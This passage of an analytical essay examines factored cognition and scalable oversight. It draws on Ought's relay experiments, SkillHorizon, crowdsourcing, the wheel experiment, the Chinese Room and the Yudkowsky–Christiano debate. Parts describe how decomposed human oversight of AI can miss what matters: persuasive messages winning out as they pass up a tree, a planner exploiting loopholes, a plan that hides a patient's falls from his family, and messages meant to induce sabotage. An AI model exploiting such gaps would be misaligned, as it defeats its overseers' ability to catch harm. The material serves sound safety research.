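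These numbers are small, and the experiment used only one model and one way of splitting questions. It shows that a decomposition can omit what the original question was about, but not that this is inevitable. The researchers suggested having the model check, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Whoever writes that instruction must already know that the task is about deception.

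Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried a related fix. They had one of Google's Gemini models first state the overall objective and then explain how each subtask bears on it. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the redesigned subtasks. But on the questions the model got wrong on its own, their accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. People also recognised unsafe plans for AI agents less often, 84.9% of the time instead of 89.7%.

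This probably happened because the model had already filled in most of the answers. It supplied 96% of them on one large set of questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its work. The comparison is observational, so the redesign may not have caused all of the difference. Still, it suggests that people can become less likely to notice what the model has missed even when they can see the whole question and an explanation of how each step serves it.

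### Local goals and whole tasks in SkillHorizon

Larger tasks give an agent more chances to do well on the parts and still fail overall. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, tested five language models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. They made tasks larger by adding work that depended on earlier results, and measured size by how much text a scripted solution exchanged with the business software. Programs checked each local goal and, separately, whether the whole task succeeded. In the maintenance business, for example, a local goal is to repair a device so that it passes its tests, but the whole task also requires the services that depend on the devices to be running again.

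Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, the share that succeeded overall fell from 92.1% at the smallest size to 65.7% at the largest. Success required meeting every local goal, so a run could pass the 80% threshold and still fail because some goals were unmet. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that good parts do not make a good whole. The published percentages imply that 356 runs at the largest size met the threshold and 122 of those failed. The agent had met every local goal in only nine of the 122.

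The threshold also allows more unfinished work as tasks grow. The smallest documentation tasks had 6 to 10 pages, so an agent above 80% had at most two left to finish. The largest had up to 105 pages, and an agent could leave 21 unfinished. Some fall in success was therefore to be expected even if the steps captured everything about the whole.

Across all sizes, 2,435 runs met every local goal and 2,424 of them succeeded, which seems to support premise 2. However, Liu and colleagues wrote the local goals knowing what the whole task required, so the goals already included many of the dependencies that the steps could have missed. For example, a page in a documentation task counts as finished only if it is up to date and matches its entry in a tracking system. The result shows that steps can contain nearly everything that matters when people who know the whole task choose them, but it is little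 evidence about steps chosen without that knowledge. In the nine failures at the largest size, all in the maintenance business, the agents had restored every device but had not met the system-wide requirements.

SkillHorizon provides more direct evidence of facts getting lost. In a simulated marketing business, agents ran calculation scripts supplied by Liu and colleagues. The business software sometimes rejected a submission even though it was exactly what the script had calculated, and the rate of these rejections rose from 3.4% in the smallest tasks to 16.5% in the largest. Most happened because the submission did not match the required earlier campaigns or the current audience figures. A person who checked only the arithmetic would have approved these submissions.

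When an agent's working history became too long, a summary replaced the older part. When the next piece of work depended on earlier results, agents passed the first check 84.5% of the time if those results were still there in full and 77.2% of the time if they had been removed. After further attempts, the gap narrowed to 91.8% versus 89.8%, perhaps because agents could look up the original records again in the business software. The two groups of checks may have differed in difficulty, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Even so, losing a fact between levels does less damage if whoever needs it can return to the source, as Ought's contributors can with a shared book.

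All of these figures depend on the set-up as well as the model. On 50 finance tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the main set-up and 84% in another that changed both how it operated the software and how it handled its history.

### Which messages reach the top

Having more contributors report the same fact would help against random losses, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the losses in a large tree such as HCH would not be random. He imagines someone far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, each person up the tree passes it on. Its truth matters only insofar as it makes people more likely to do so. An exponentially large tree would contain many such messages, and those that reached the top would be the ones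 people were most inclined to repeat.

A small advantage at each level is enough for gripping messages to dominate at the top. Suppose people pass on one in five ordinary messages and three in five gripping ones, and 1% of the messages at the bottom are gripping. After three levels, 21% of the remaining messages are gripping, and after six levels, 88% are. This can happen even if everyone sincerely passes on what seems most important. Wentworth adds that people tend to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing and more likely to be passed up.

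The computer engineer Wei Dai, himself sceptical of HCH, doubts that Wentworth can support this from experience with human organisations. Economists' explanations of wasted effort in organisations generally assume that members have different interests. Copies of one person would share the same interests, and an idealised tree also has unlimited free labour, so work that is merely slow and detailed need not be a serious obstacle. Dai asked why the familiar problems should remain under those conditions. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were not trying to take credit from one another, and that they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also sees support for his view in an experiment where people solved problems in relays.

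Dai's objection is strong against a general comparison with bureaucracies, because 20 employees are not copies of one person with unlimited help. It is weaker against the argument about selection, which requires only that readers find some messages more compelling than others. Using copies may even make the problem worse, since an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest. Neither side has measured how large the effect would be. Rohin Shah accepted that it could become a major problem but saw no good evidence that it alone would make teams of agents useless. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if people in the tree could run experiments, which would give them a way to reject compelling but false claims.

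A hospital could prevent this kind of selection by allowing only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" as answers, since neither leaves room for a persuasive argument. But then the pharmacist couldn't report that the dose is acceptable only if the patient has a weekly blood test. Longer reports can include more facts, but they also leave more room for persuasion.

### The hypothesis that good parts make a good whole

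*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes a system that works only if these omissions are manageable. A planner, an AI model more capable than people, breaks a hard task into subtasks. A second model, at about human level and trained to match people's values, solves each subtask and rates the solution. The planner combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the complete answer is correct. Training rewards the planner for a correct answer and for subtask solutions that the second model rates highly. Developers can keep updating the second model as people's values change, so that the planner's training reflects their current values.

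Nobody judges whether the complete solution serves people's values. Mai and colleagues assume that it will if the parts do, which they call part-to-complete generalization. They do not claim that this happens automatically, and they illustrate how it can fail with an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. The agent has three subtasks, each harmless: ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. If the agent does them in that order, it makes one booking. If it books every restaurant that each guest mentions before looking for one they all like, it makes twelve bookings for four guests with three favourites each. A program that checks only whether the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes would accept both versions.

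Mai and colleagues hope the planner will learn what people intended when they approved the parts, and will apply it when it combines them. A planner that has learned from many judgements that people dislike waste might well avoid eleven unnecessary bookings, even though nobody judged a complete evening. It is less clear how approving single medicines could teach a planner about the liver enzyme, unless it already knew the pharmacology. They also argue that a planner would find it hard to exploit loopholes because every part has to pass its own check, but every part does pass in the restaurant example.

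They suggest testing the assumption by sandwiching, in which people who know little about a subject supervise a model that knows more, and the result is scored against a standard those people never see. Non-experts would give feedback on partial solutions to risky tasks that normally need an expert. In a hospital, for example, nurses could approve or reject individual medicines, a planner could learn from their feedback, and specialists could then assess its complete plans. The most informative figure would be the share of plans that the specialists reject even though the nurses approved every part. Comparing it with the figure for a planner that received no feedback on the parts would show how much that feedback improved the whole plans. However, the test only works for tasks that some expert can judge as a whole, and the proposal is meant for tasks that no expert can.

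Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make the assumption more likely to hold. Developers could restrict how the planner combines solutions, for example by forbidding it to repeat one action inside another, which would rule out the twelve bookings. They could have the planner summarise the complete solution so that the second model can judge it, at least imperfectly. They could also keep the subtasks about as difficult as the second model can handle, because simpler subtasks leave more of the difficulty in combining them.

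That last suggestion conflicts with the usual aim of making steps easy to check, because the simplest steps may leave the most unchecked decisions to the planner. Mai and colleagues had not tested their hypothesis when they published it, and they say the success of the whole approach depends on it. If it held, people would have a reason to trust the planner's decisions, but they still would not have seen how the planner combined the parts.

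## Experiments in which people solve a problem in short pieces

Before Ought asked people to judge arguments about film reviews, it ran a less structured experiment in which programmers solved problems in ten-minute turns. Each programmer had to read what the earlier ones had left, make some progress and hand over to someone new. Nobody had divided the problems in advance, so the programmers also had to find a good way to split them.

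### Ten minutes each on a Project Euler problem

Buck Shlegeris, who had helped to develop iterated amplification, suggested the game. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write an email to the second player. Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take some programming to solve. The cube of 345 is 41,063,625, and its digits can be rearranged to give two more cubes, those of 384 and 405. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours, but he didn't expect to make much progress in ten minutes. The program is short once someone thinks to sort the digits of every cube, so that rearrangements of one another become identical, and then count the matches.

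He expected working in pieces to slow some tasks much more than others. Building the visible part of a web application might take less than twice as long as usual. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools might be impossible in ten-minute pieces, however many copies of him took part.

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah guessed that a relay would need more than 50 times as long as he would to solve the cubes problem. That is over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, but he thought that even there the fifth player might ignore the notes from the first four and solve the problem from scratch.

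Ought ran the relay from September to November 2018. Each new player took over a shared document for notes and a shared editor for code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically. One of the simpler problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem.

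The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They worked for 48 hours and solved four problems. The average time per problem started was 72 minutes, which would have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But some problems got hours of work and others only a turn or two, so the average isn't a reliable measure of how much slower the relay was.

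The count of four also leaves out some near misses. *A Scoop of Blancmange* requires an area to eight decimal places, and after 13 attempts the players' answer was wrong only in the last place. Seven people made considerable progress on *Empty Chairs* but did not finish it. On *Prize Strings*, the players built quickly on one another's work and had the right answer after three attempts.

### The bug that forty-one players inherited

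The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on *Pandigital Step Numbers*. They had to count the pandigital step numbers with at most 40 digits. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by exactly one, as in 45,656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. There are far too many candidates to check one by one, so a program has to build up the count digit by digit, keeping a row of ten marks to record which digits have appeared.

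One line of the players' code marked the first digit as missing. The smallest number that qualifies is 9,876,543,210, and its only 9 is at the front, so a program with this mistake would never count it. The line was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought the code had become too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

A player who didn't know what the row of marks was for could read that line and see nothing odd about it. Running the program on ten-digit numbers alone, where the right count is one, would probably have exposed the mistake, but someone had to think of that test. Ought later collected strategies from players, and one was to write tests for each subproblem.

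One player remembered opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole turn. This player made the most progress when someone had already set out what to do next. For a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A competent programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

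The primality test is the kind of step that factored cognition requires, since one person can write it and another can check it. But whoever asked for it had understood enough of the problem to see that it was needed. Players also made handovers easier by using square brackets and strikethrough to show which notes were worth reading, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the problem. Ought concluded that a group did well when each player left the next in a better position, even if that player made less progress, and that people needed several turns to learn this.

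### What the relay can show

Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or fewer than three per volunteer, and a small group did much of the work, so most people stopped at about the point where they might have started to improve. Some would not have been able to solve these problems alone either. Players also couldn't be confident that the strangers before them had left no bugs. Ought ran no controlled comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

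A simple calculation shows why the time limit matters so much. Suppose one person needs eight minutes to understand a problem and 52 minutes to solve it. In a relay with ten-minute turns, each player spends eight minutes catching up and has two left, so solving the problem takes 26 players and 260 minutes in total. With half-hour turns, each player has 22 useful minutes, so three players can finish in a total of 76 minutes. If catching up takes ten minutes, the ten-minute relay makes no progress, however many people join. Shah later said that he would have been much more optimistic if each person had about 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

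The relay also differed from the tree that Ought had in mind, because every player could see all the earlier notes and code. In a tree, a contributor sees only a question that somebody wrote for them. Ought tested the tree in the same period with Mosaic, software that splits a question into separate workspaces. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

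Questions that one person answers in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups solved only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more total time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It blamed the 90-second limit for making people frantic, and became more interested in limiting how many characters a workspace could receive and send. It used limits of that kind in the film-review experiment.

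To save time, Ought also introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. This was sensible with only an hour available, but a success in such a session is evidence only about the parts that the other participants did, because the oracles supplied the rest.

### Do companies already show the result?

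John Wentworth thought the outcome was predictable. In a post he labelled a one-sided rant, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting up intellectual work. A participant had told him that players mostly repeated one another's efforts until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Shah had imagined something very similar. If the participant's account is accurate, some of the four solved problems are evidence of one programmer's skill and provide little evidence about decomposition. But the account is one person's recollection, and it doesn't fit *Prize Strings*, where the players did build on one another's work.

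Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary business. A company owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law, even though people have for centuries had good reasons to solve this problem. He has seen the same problem when product designers who can't program work with engineers who don't know what the designers want.

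An engineer who had worked on laser systems agreed, and said that in his experience good teams avoid the problem by constantly explaining things to one another, until each member understands much of what the others know. Ten people working this way can design a better device than any one of them could alone. The easiest way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, but nobody will suggest that if the laser specialist knows only about lasers. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. If he is right, such teams succeed partly because their members share more context than factored cognition allows.

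Wei Dai's reply, which also came up in the dispute over persuasive messages, was that members of an idealised tree share the same goals and that their labour is free. Neither is true of a company. The relay provides some evidence against the first half of this reply, because its players were volunteers with a common goal and no careers at stake, and they still found it hard to take over from one another. It provides almost none against the second half, because 48 hours is far from unlimited labour. A tree with free labour could use 99 of every 100 turns for tidying notes and testing code. When another commenter proposed something like this, Wentworth answered that designing the rules for such a system would be about as hard as the problem it was meant to solve.

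The two also disagreed about what makes coordination difficult. Economists usually explain prices as a way to deal with conflicting interests, but Wentworth argued that prices also carry information, which people need even if they all want the same thing. A third participant, who lived in a shared house, gave an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would estimate their own risk and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Everyone trusted the others to be honest, yet the payments still saved a great deal of negotiation, because nobody had to work out how much an outing was worth to somebody else. Dai accepted the example, but added that conflicting interests make pricing even less efficient.

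Shah gave a different reason for optimism. A large organisation has to teach its working methods to each new employee, but engineers running many copies of one AI model have to develop a method only once. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that a plan that depends on such a method should make the method central, and that people should test it with human participants as soon as possible. The relay did not test this, because its players had little chance to develop a method.

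### Articles that no contributor saw whole

Paid online work provides more encouraging examples. Companies and researchers have long divided large jobs into microtasks that a stranger can do in a few minutes. Engineers now borrow these methods for language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) identifies, from 107 papers, ways of organising crowds that also suit chains of model calls, such as giving several workers the same task to get more varied answers.

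CrowdForge, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, produced short encyclopedia articles by dividing the work into small tasks. Several workers wrote outlines, and others could vote for the best one or merge the best parts of each. Other workers each collected a single fact for one heading, and another group turned a handful of facts into a paragraph. Five articles about New York City took an average of 36 subtasks and cost $3.26 each. The researchers also paid eight individuals about the same amount each to write an article alone. The crowd's articles averaged 658 words, compared with 393 for the articles written by individuals.

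In CrowdForge, someone wrote the outline before anyone had gathered the facts. Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon later objected that people doing real research first gather information, then decide what is important and what is missing, and only then settle on a structure (Spice, 2016, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*). He built the Knowledge Accelerator with Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang and Ji Eun Kim to let the structure emerge from the work without any one person keeping track of it.

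The Knowledge Accelerator answered practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, what to do about a solid yellow light on a PlayStation 3, and which day trips to take from Barcelona. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, searched the web for useful passages. A machine-learning program sorted what they found, used it to create new assignments, and outlined the final article. Each worker dealt with only a small part of the article.

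The researchers tested the system on 11 questions. Paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than the comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and sources workers had cited more than three times. Travel was an exception, perhaps because travel websites are already very good. An article cost about $100, though Kittur thought a plain list would be much cheaper.

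This is good evidence that people who each see a small part can produce a coherent whole, at least for this kind of article, but weaker evidence that the articles were correct. The reviewers were also Mechanical Turk workers (Schaffhauser, 2016, *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing*). They could judge whether instructions for unblocking a drain were clear and seemed complete, but they probably hadn't tried them.

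Some workers also needed to see more than a small piece of the material, because the pieces had to fit together. To sort hundreds of passages into categories, a worker has to know roughly what the other passages are about. In *Alloy*, Chang, Kittur and Hahn describe a system that relaxed the limit on context for this step by letting workers sample and search the whole collection instead of giving each a fixed batch to classify. The machine then used their examples to group similar passages.

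A finished article is also much easier to understand than most decisions a large tree would produce, because it is a few pages long and written to explain something. Someone with a broken PlayStation can read it in ten minutes and may understand the repair better than any of its writers. The 41 players' program had no such explanation, and a verdict that combines ten answers of "acceptable" has none either.

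### When the plan has to change

The Knowledge Accelerator's designers knew from the start that it had to produce an article answering a practical question, but larger projects often change as people learn more about them. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 online workers in six teams. Each team had to complete a web development project by following a workflow, a plan that specifies the tasks and their order in advance. The researchers examined the workers' chats, survey answers and finished work.

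The workflows helped people coordinate, because everyone could see who was supposed to do what. But they often prevented workers from changing the plan when it no longer suited the project. Suppose one worker is assigned to design a form for customers' details and another to build the database that stores them. If the second worker discovers that the company already stores those details elsewhere, the form is unnecessary, but this worker's only task is to build the database. Retelny and colleagues concluded that crowdsourcing with fixed workflows may be unable to handle complex work, because complex goals require people to adapt as they go.

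Six case studies can't establish a general limit, and the conclusion doesn't apply directly to every factored task. In Ought's trees, nobody plans all the subquestions in advance, and a contributor can read one answer before deciding what to ask next. But contributors can't change the question they received. If someone three levels down discovers that the whole line of inquiry is pointless, they can only say so in their answer and hope that the people above them understand why it matters and pass it on.

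Projects that divide work into very small pieces sometimes keep a few people who know the whole project. At the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, six employees from other projects completed microtasks for a web application in their spare time, while two full-time engineers managed the work. Those two engineers are the obvious people to ask why the application works as it does.

### The wheel that got faster

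Ought counted solved problems, and Kittur and his colleagues collected ratings of articles, but none of these experiments measured what the contributors understood. In an experiment at the Catholic University of Lille, the behavioural scientist Maxime Derex and three colleagues measured both how well a group's product worked and how well each contributor understood it.

The product was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could fix at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's moment of inertia and centre of mass determine how quickly it descends. The wheel is easier to set spinning when the weights are close to the axle, because its moment of inertia is lower. It gets a better start when the top and right weights are further out than the others, because its centre of mass is then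 off the axle. These two effects partly conflict, since moving a weight outwards for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangements balance them.

Students took part in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel as fast as possible, then left. The next student saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two, so they had a reason to pass on useful arrangements.

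After their attempts, all participants took a separate test with ten pairs of wheels. For each pair, they had to say which wheel would be faster, or that neither would. Five pairs tested the effect of inertia and five the effect of the centre of mass. Random guessing would score about 3.3 out of 10. The test required something close to two of the abilities that indicate understanding: saying what would change a result and handling a similar new case.

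Fourteen chains, with 70 students in total, produced these averages:

| | First student | Fifth student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the wheel (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | Fastest possible: about 154 |
| Understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 | Random guessing: about 3.3 |

The chains achieved more than 70% of the improvement that was still possible after the first student. The fifth student understood the wheel no better than the first, and neither understood it well. The students kept whatever had worked and changed it a little, so the wheels improved without anyone having to know why.

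In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory of up to 340 characters for the next person. The wheels improved about as fast as before. Understanding barely changed, though students at the end of the chain did slightly better if they had inherited a theory. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, only six got one that covered both, and 18 got an irrelevant one.

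A theory about one effect improved students' answers about that effect but worsened their answers about the other. Students who had read that the weights should be balanced and close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced one does. Derex and his colleagues found the same pattern among students with no theory who happened to try only balanced wheels, which suggests that the narrower range of attempts was responsible. In factored tasks that rely on summaries, a short explanation can likewise be true and still leave the next person understanding less about what it omits. However, the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and some of the groups were small.

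### How far the result reaches

The wheel experiment provides the most direct evidence that a group can succeed without its members understanding why, because it tested success and understanding separately. The fifth student built a better wheel but did not give better answers about wheels. The relay did not test the two separately, so a failure could mean that players didn't understand the problem or that they ran out of time, and a success might have come from one player who understood everything.

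The experiment is less direct evidence about someone who endorses every step, because no student followed a chain from beginning to end. Each saw at most the last two arrangements from the previous student. The experiment didn't include anyone who read the record of all 25 attempts and their speeds. Such a reader might well have worked out both effects, and would have been more like the doctor who makes all 41 judgements.

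The students also got a time for every wheel, so they could keep an improvement without knowing why it worked. Most decisions don't come with such feedback. The relay players didn't have it either, because the Project Euler website only marks answers right or wrong, and a near miss counted the same as a large error. A doctor can't try 25 treatment plans on a patient one after another and keep the best, so she has to rely much more on reasons. A lack of understanding probably hurts groups least when they can test results often and easily.

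In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies culture at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment but pointed out that the students had some understanding, even if it was imperfect. They did not experiment at random, and they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and his colleagues accept that people's intelligence plays some part. Their data support Morin, since the average score was higher than guessing would give, and the students' sensible first intuitions probably made the wheels improve faster.

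The flat scores are also consistent with a modest gain in understanding. The researchers estimated that understanding changed by −0.04 points from one student to the next, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25. At the upper end, the fifth student would have scored one point higher than the first. In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues published a partial replication in which understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They argued that people's ability to reason about physical objects matters more to technological progress than the first experiment suggested.

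In both experiments, groups improved a wheel over successive participants, but understanding improved with it in only one. Even in that one, it isn't obvious which improvement caused the other. Students who inherit a fast wheel have a good example to learn from, so they may understand more because the wheel is better.

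## Whether a system can understand what no member of it understands

None of the students in the wheel experiment understood the faster wheels they built, but someone might reply that the chain of students did. One could say the same of the 41 strangers who each make one judgement about the treatment plan. Premise 3 of the step-by-step argument holds that whoever understands the steps and joining rules understands the result. None of the 41 understands more than one step, so only the group could meet that condition. Philosophers have long argued over whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands.

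### The man with the rulebook

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless shapes to him, but he has rules in English for which shapes to hand back in response to others. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. In one story, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The room can correctly answer that the customer did not eat the hamburger, though the story never says so. With good enough rules, nobody outside can distinguish the answers from a native speaker's, yet Searle doesn't know that the story is about food.

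Searle argued against the claim that a computer literally understands a language if it runs the right program. He reasoned that the computer does only what the man does, so if following the program gives the man no understanding, it gives the computer none either.

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, because people can describe digestion as information processing.

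Many philosophers were unconvinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's objection that a whole may understand Chinese even if no part of it does. David Cole and Ned Block argued that memorising the rules would not turn the man into the system, and that the result would be more like two minds in one head. Cole also pointed out that if people outside ask in Chinese about the speaker's height or breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle, whose memories and opinions have no influence on them.

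Both sides of this dispute accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, although he can carry out every step, check it against the rulebook and endorse it. If he memorises everything, he becomes a single endorser, like the doctor who makes all 41 judgements, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

The room is still an imperfect counterexample to premise 3. The man understands his steps only as operations on shapes, and a defender of the premise can insist that someone who really understood them would know what the characters meant. The doctor, by contrast, knows what a dose and an allergy are, so she is much less like the man than one of Ought's contributors would be when working through an unfamiliar list.

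A 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the forerunners of Searle's argument, comes closer to a factored task. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium each do small calculations on binary numbers from a neighbour and pass the results on. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Every student understood their own calculations, and an inspector could have checked and approved them all without discovering that there was a sentence to translate.

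### Good people without an overview

Cole's point about whose opinions the answers express has a counterpart in AI safety. If a tree of people understands something that none of its members understands, it is unclear whether the members' good intentions affect how the tree uses that understanding.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano added replies to the text. Yudkowsky recalled asking what a large amplification tree would look like before anyone trained a model to imitate it. Christiano had described people who live for a single day, pass around one another's phone numbers, and have no idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

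Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky accepts that the room can understand Chinese. He infers that the man inside can't make the room order the food he likes. He thinks that, in general, a person's good values can guide only what that person understands. Even if decent people operated a computing machine by hand and could depart from the rules whenever they thought it right, they wouldn't know when to do so. Similarly, a pharmacist who would never harm a patient wouldn't know to intervene if the third and sixth medicines interacted dangerously and he saw only the sixth.

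Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and it can go faster if it takes account of curvature, or how quickly the slope of the error changes. A full table of curvatures, the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. The method avoids writing out this table H by working out its effect on one direction *v* at a time, for example by comparing two slopes:

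Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

Here θ stands for the network's current numbers, g for the slope of the error and ε for a very small step.

People can partly understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. Yudkowsky knew of no similar metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the Hessian-free method in an engineering design, and he thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. His imagined workers start the day knowing arithmetic, can understand algebra by evening, and then stop for good. He could not see how any number of them would arrive at the method unless they were blindly operating a machine whose intelligence they did not share. In that case, their good values would have no more effect than the man's taste in food.

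Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said his case had never depended on such a guarantee. In his view, systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some measure. His plan was to start with weak workers who do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. This is an argument that people could trust the system, if the plan worked, even though nobody in it had the overview that Yudkowsky found missing.

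Innocent steps can combine to produce harmful optimisation. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a tree that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. In the treatment plan, the description might be that the patient wants to keep living at home. If his family would move him into care after another fall, the plan that keeps him at home longest may be one that stops them from hearing about his falls. Christiano concludes that workers must know which kinds of optimisation to avoid, as well as being sensible. This partly concedes Yudkowsky's point, because the workers then need some understanding of how their steps combine.

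### How far thinking can be divided

The rest of the disagreement was about whether the workers could arrive at the method at all. Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment, using simpler tasks, since developing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split a task like inventing the Hessian-free method into tiny pieces without becoming "human transistors", and that good demonstrations might come within a year or two. Two years later, in reply to a reader's question, he said that they had not come and that progress was much slower than he had hoped, although he was fairly happy with the work on easier physics problems. In December 2020, he and Barnes reported that obfuscated arguments had been a persistent obstacle in debates about such problems.

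The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 shows that a large group of software agents can produce a result that perhaps no person understands. But those agents started with far more mathematical knowledge than just arithmetic, so the proof doesn't settle Yudkowsky's question about workers who each know very little.

A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's text thought the answer depended on how long each worker has. The participant found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could replace one scientist working for a year. A trillion scientists with ten minutes each seemed much less promising, although they would supply about 40,000 times as much labour as the 100,000 working 40-hour weeks. As in Ought's relay, the problem is the time each worker needs to catch up. The participant guessed a day or two, which leaves most of a week free but is far longer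 than ten minutes. With only ten minutes each, the knowledge would have to be spread across people who each hold a fragment.

Christiano answered that knowledge, like work, can be divided. A group could represent a theory as whatever satisfies two constraints, with one person responsible for each constraint. If this works, the group can use the theory to answer questions even though neither person knows it. A third person who combines their answers may know only that both constraints hold in a particular case.

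### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

How much each worker can read matters, as well as how long they have. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work could easily confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day and can look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, and forwards anything longer without looking at it.

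The low-bandwidth restriction is a security measure. Christiano worried about attacks, meaning messages that make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. If every message is short and simple enough, people can search for attacks in advance.

Christiano estimated that ten people who each tried a new message every 30 seconds could test about two million a year. By concentrating on suspicious messages, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would, so their work could be worth between 20 million and two billion random tests. He therefore felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ messages to contain no attack. He felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the danger would begin. These were guesses, and nobody had run the search. Saunders worked out roughly how much a person could read within each limit:

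| Kind of message | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The allowance for typical English is larger because such text is predictable. The figures in the first row amount to about six likely choices for each word.

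People who each see only a small part of something may still reach correct verdicts about the whole. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on down to a single pixel, which is all the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. The judge would then help establish that the image shows a cat after seeing only one pixel of it.

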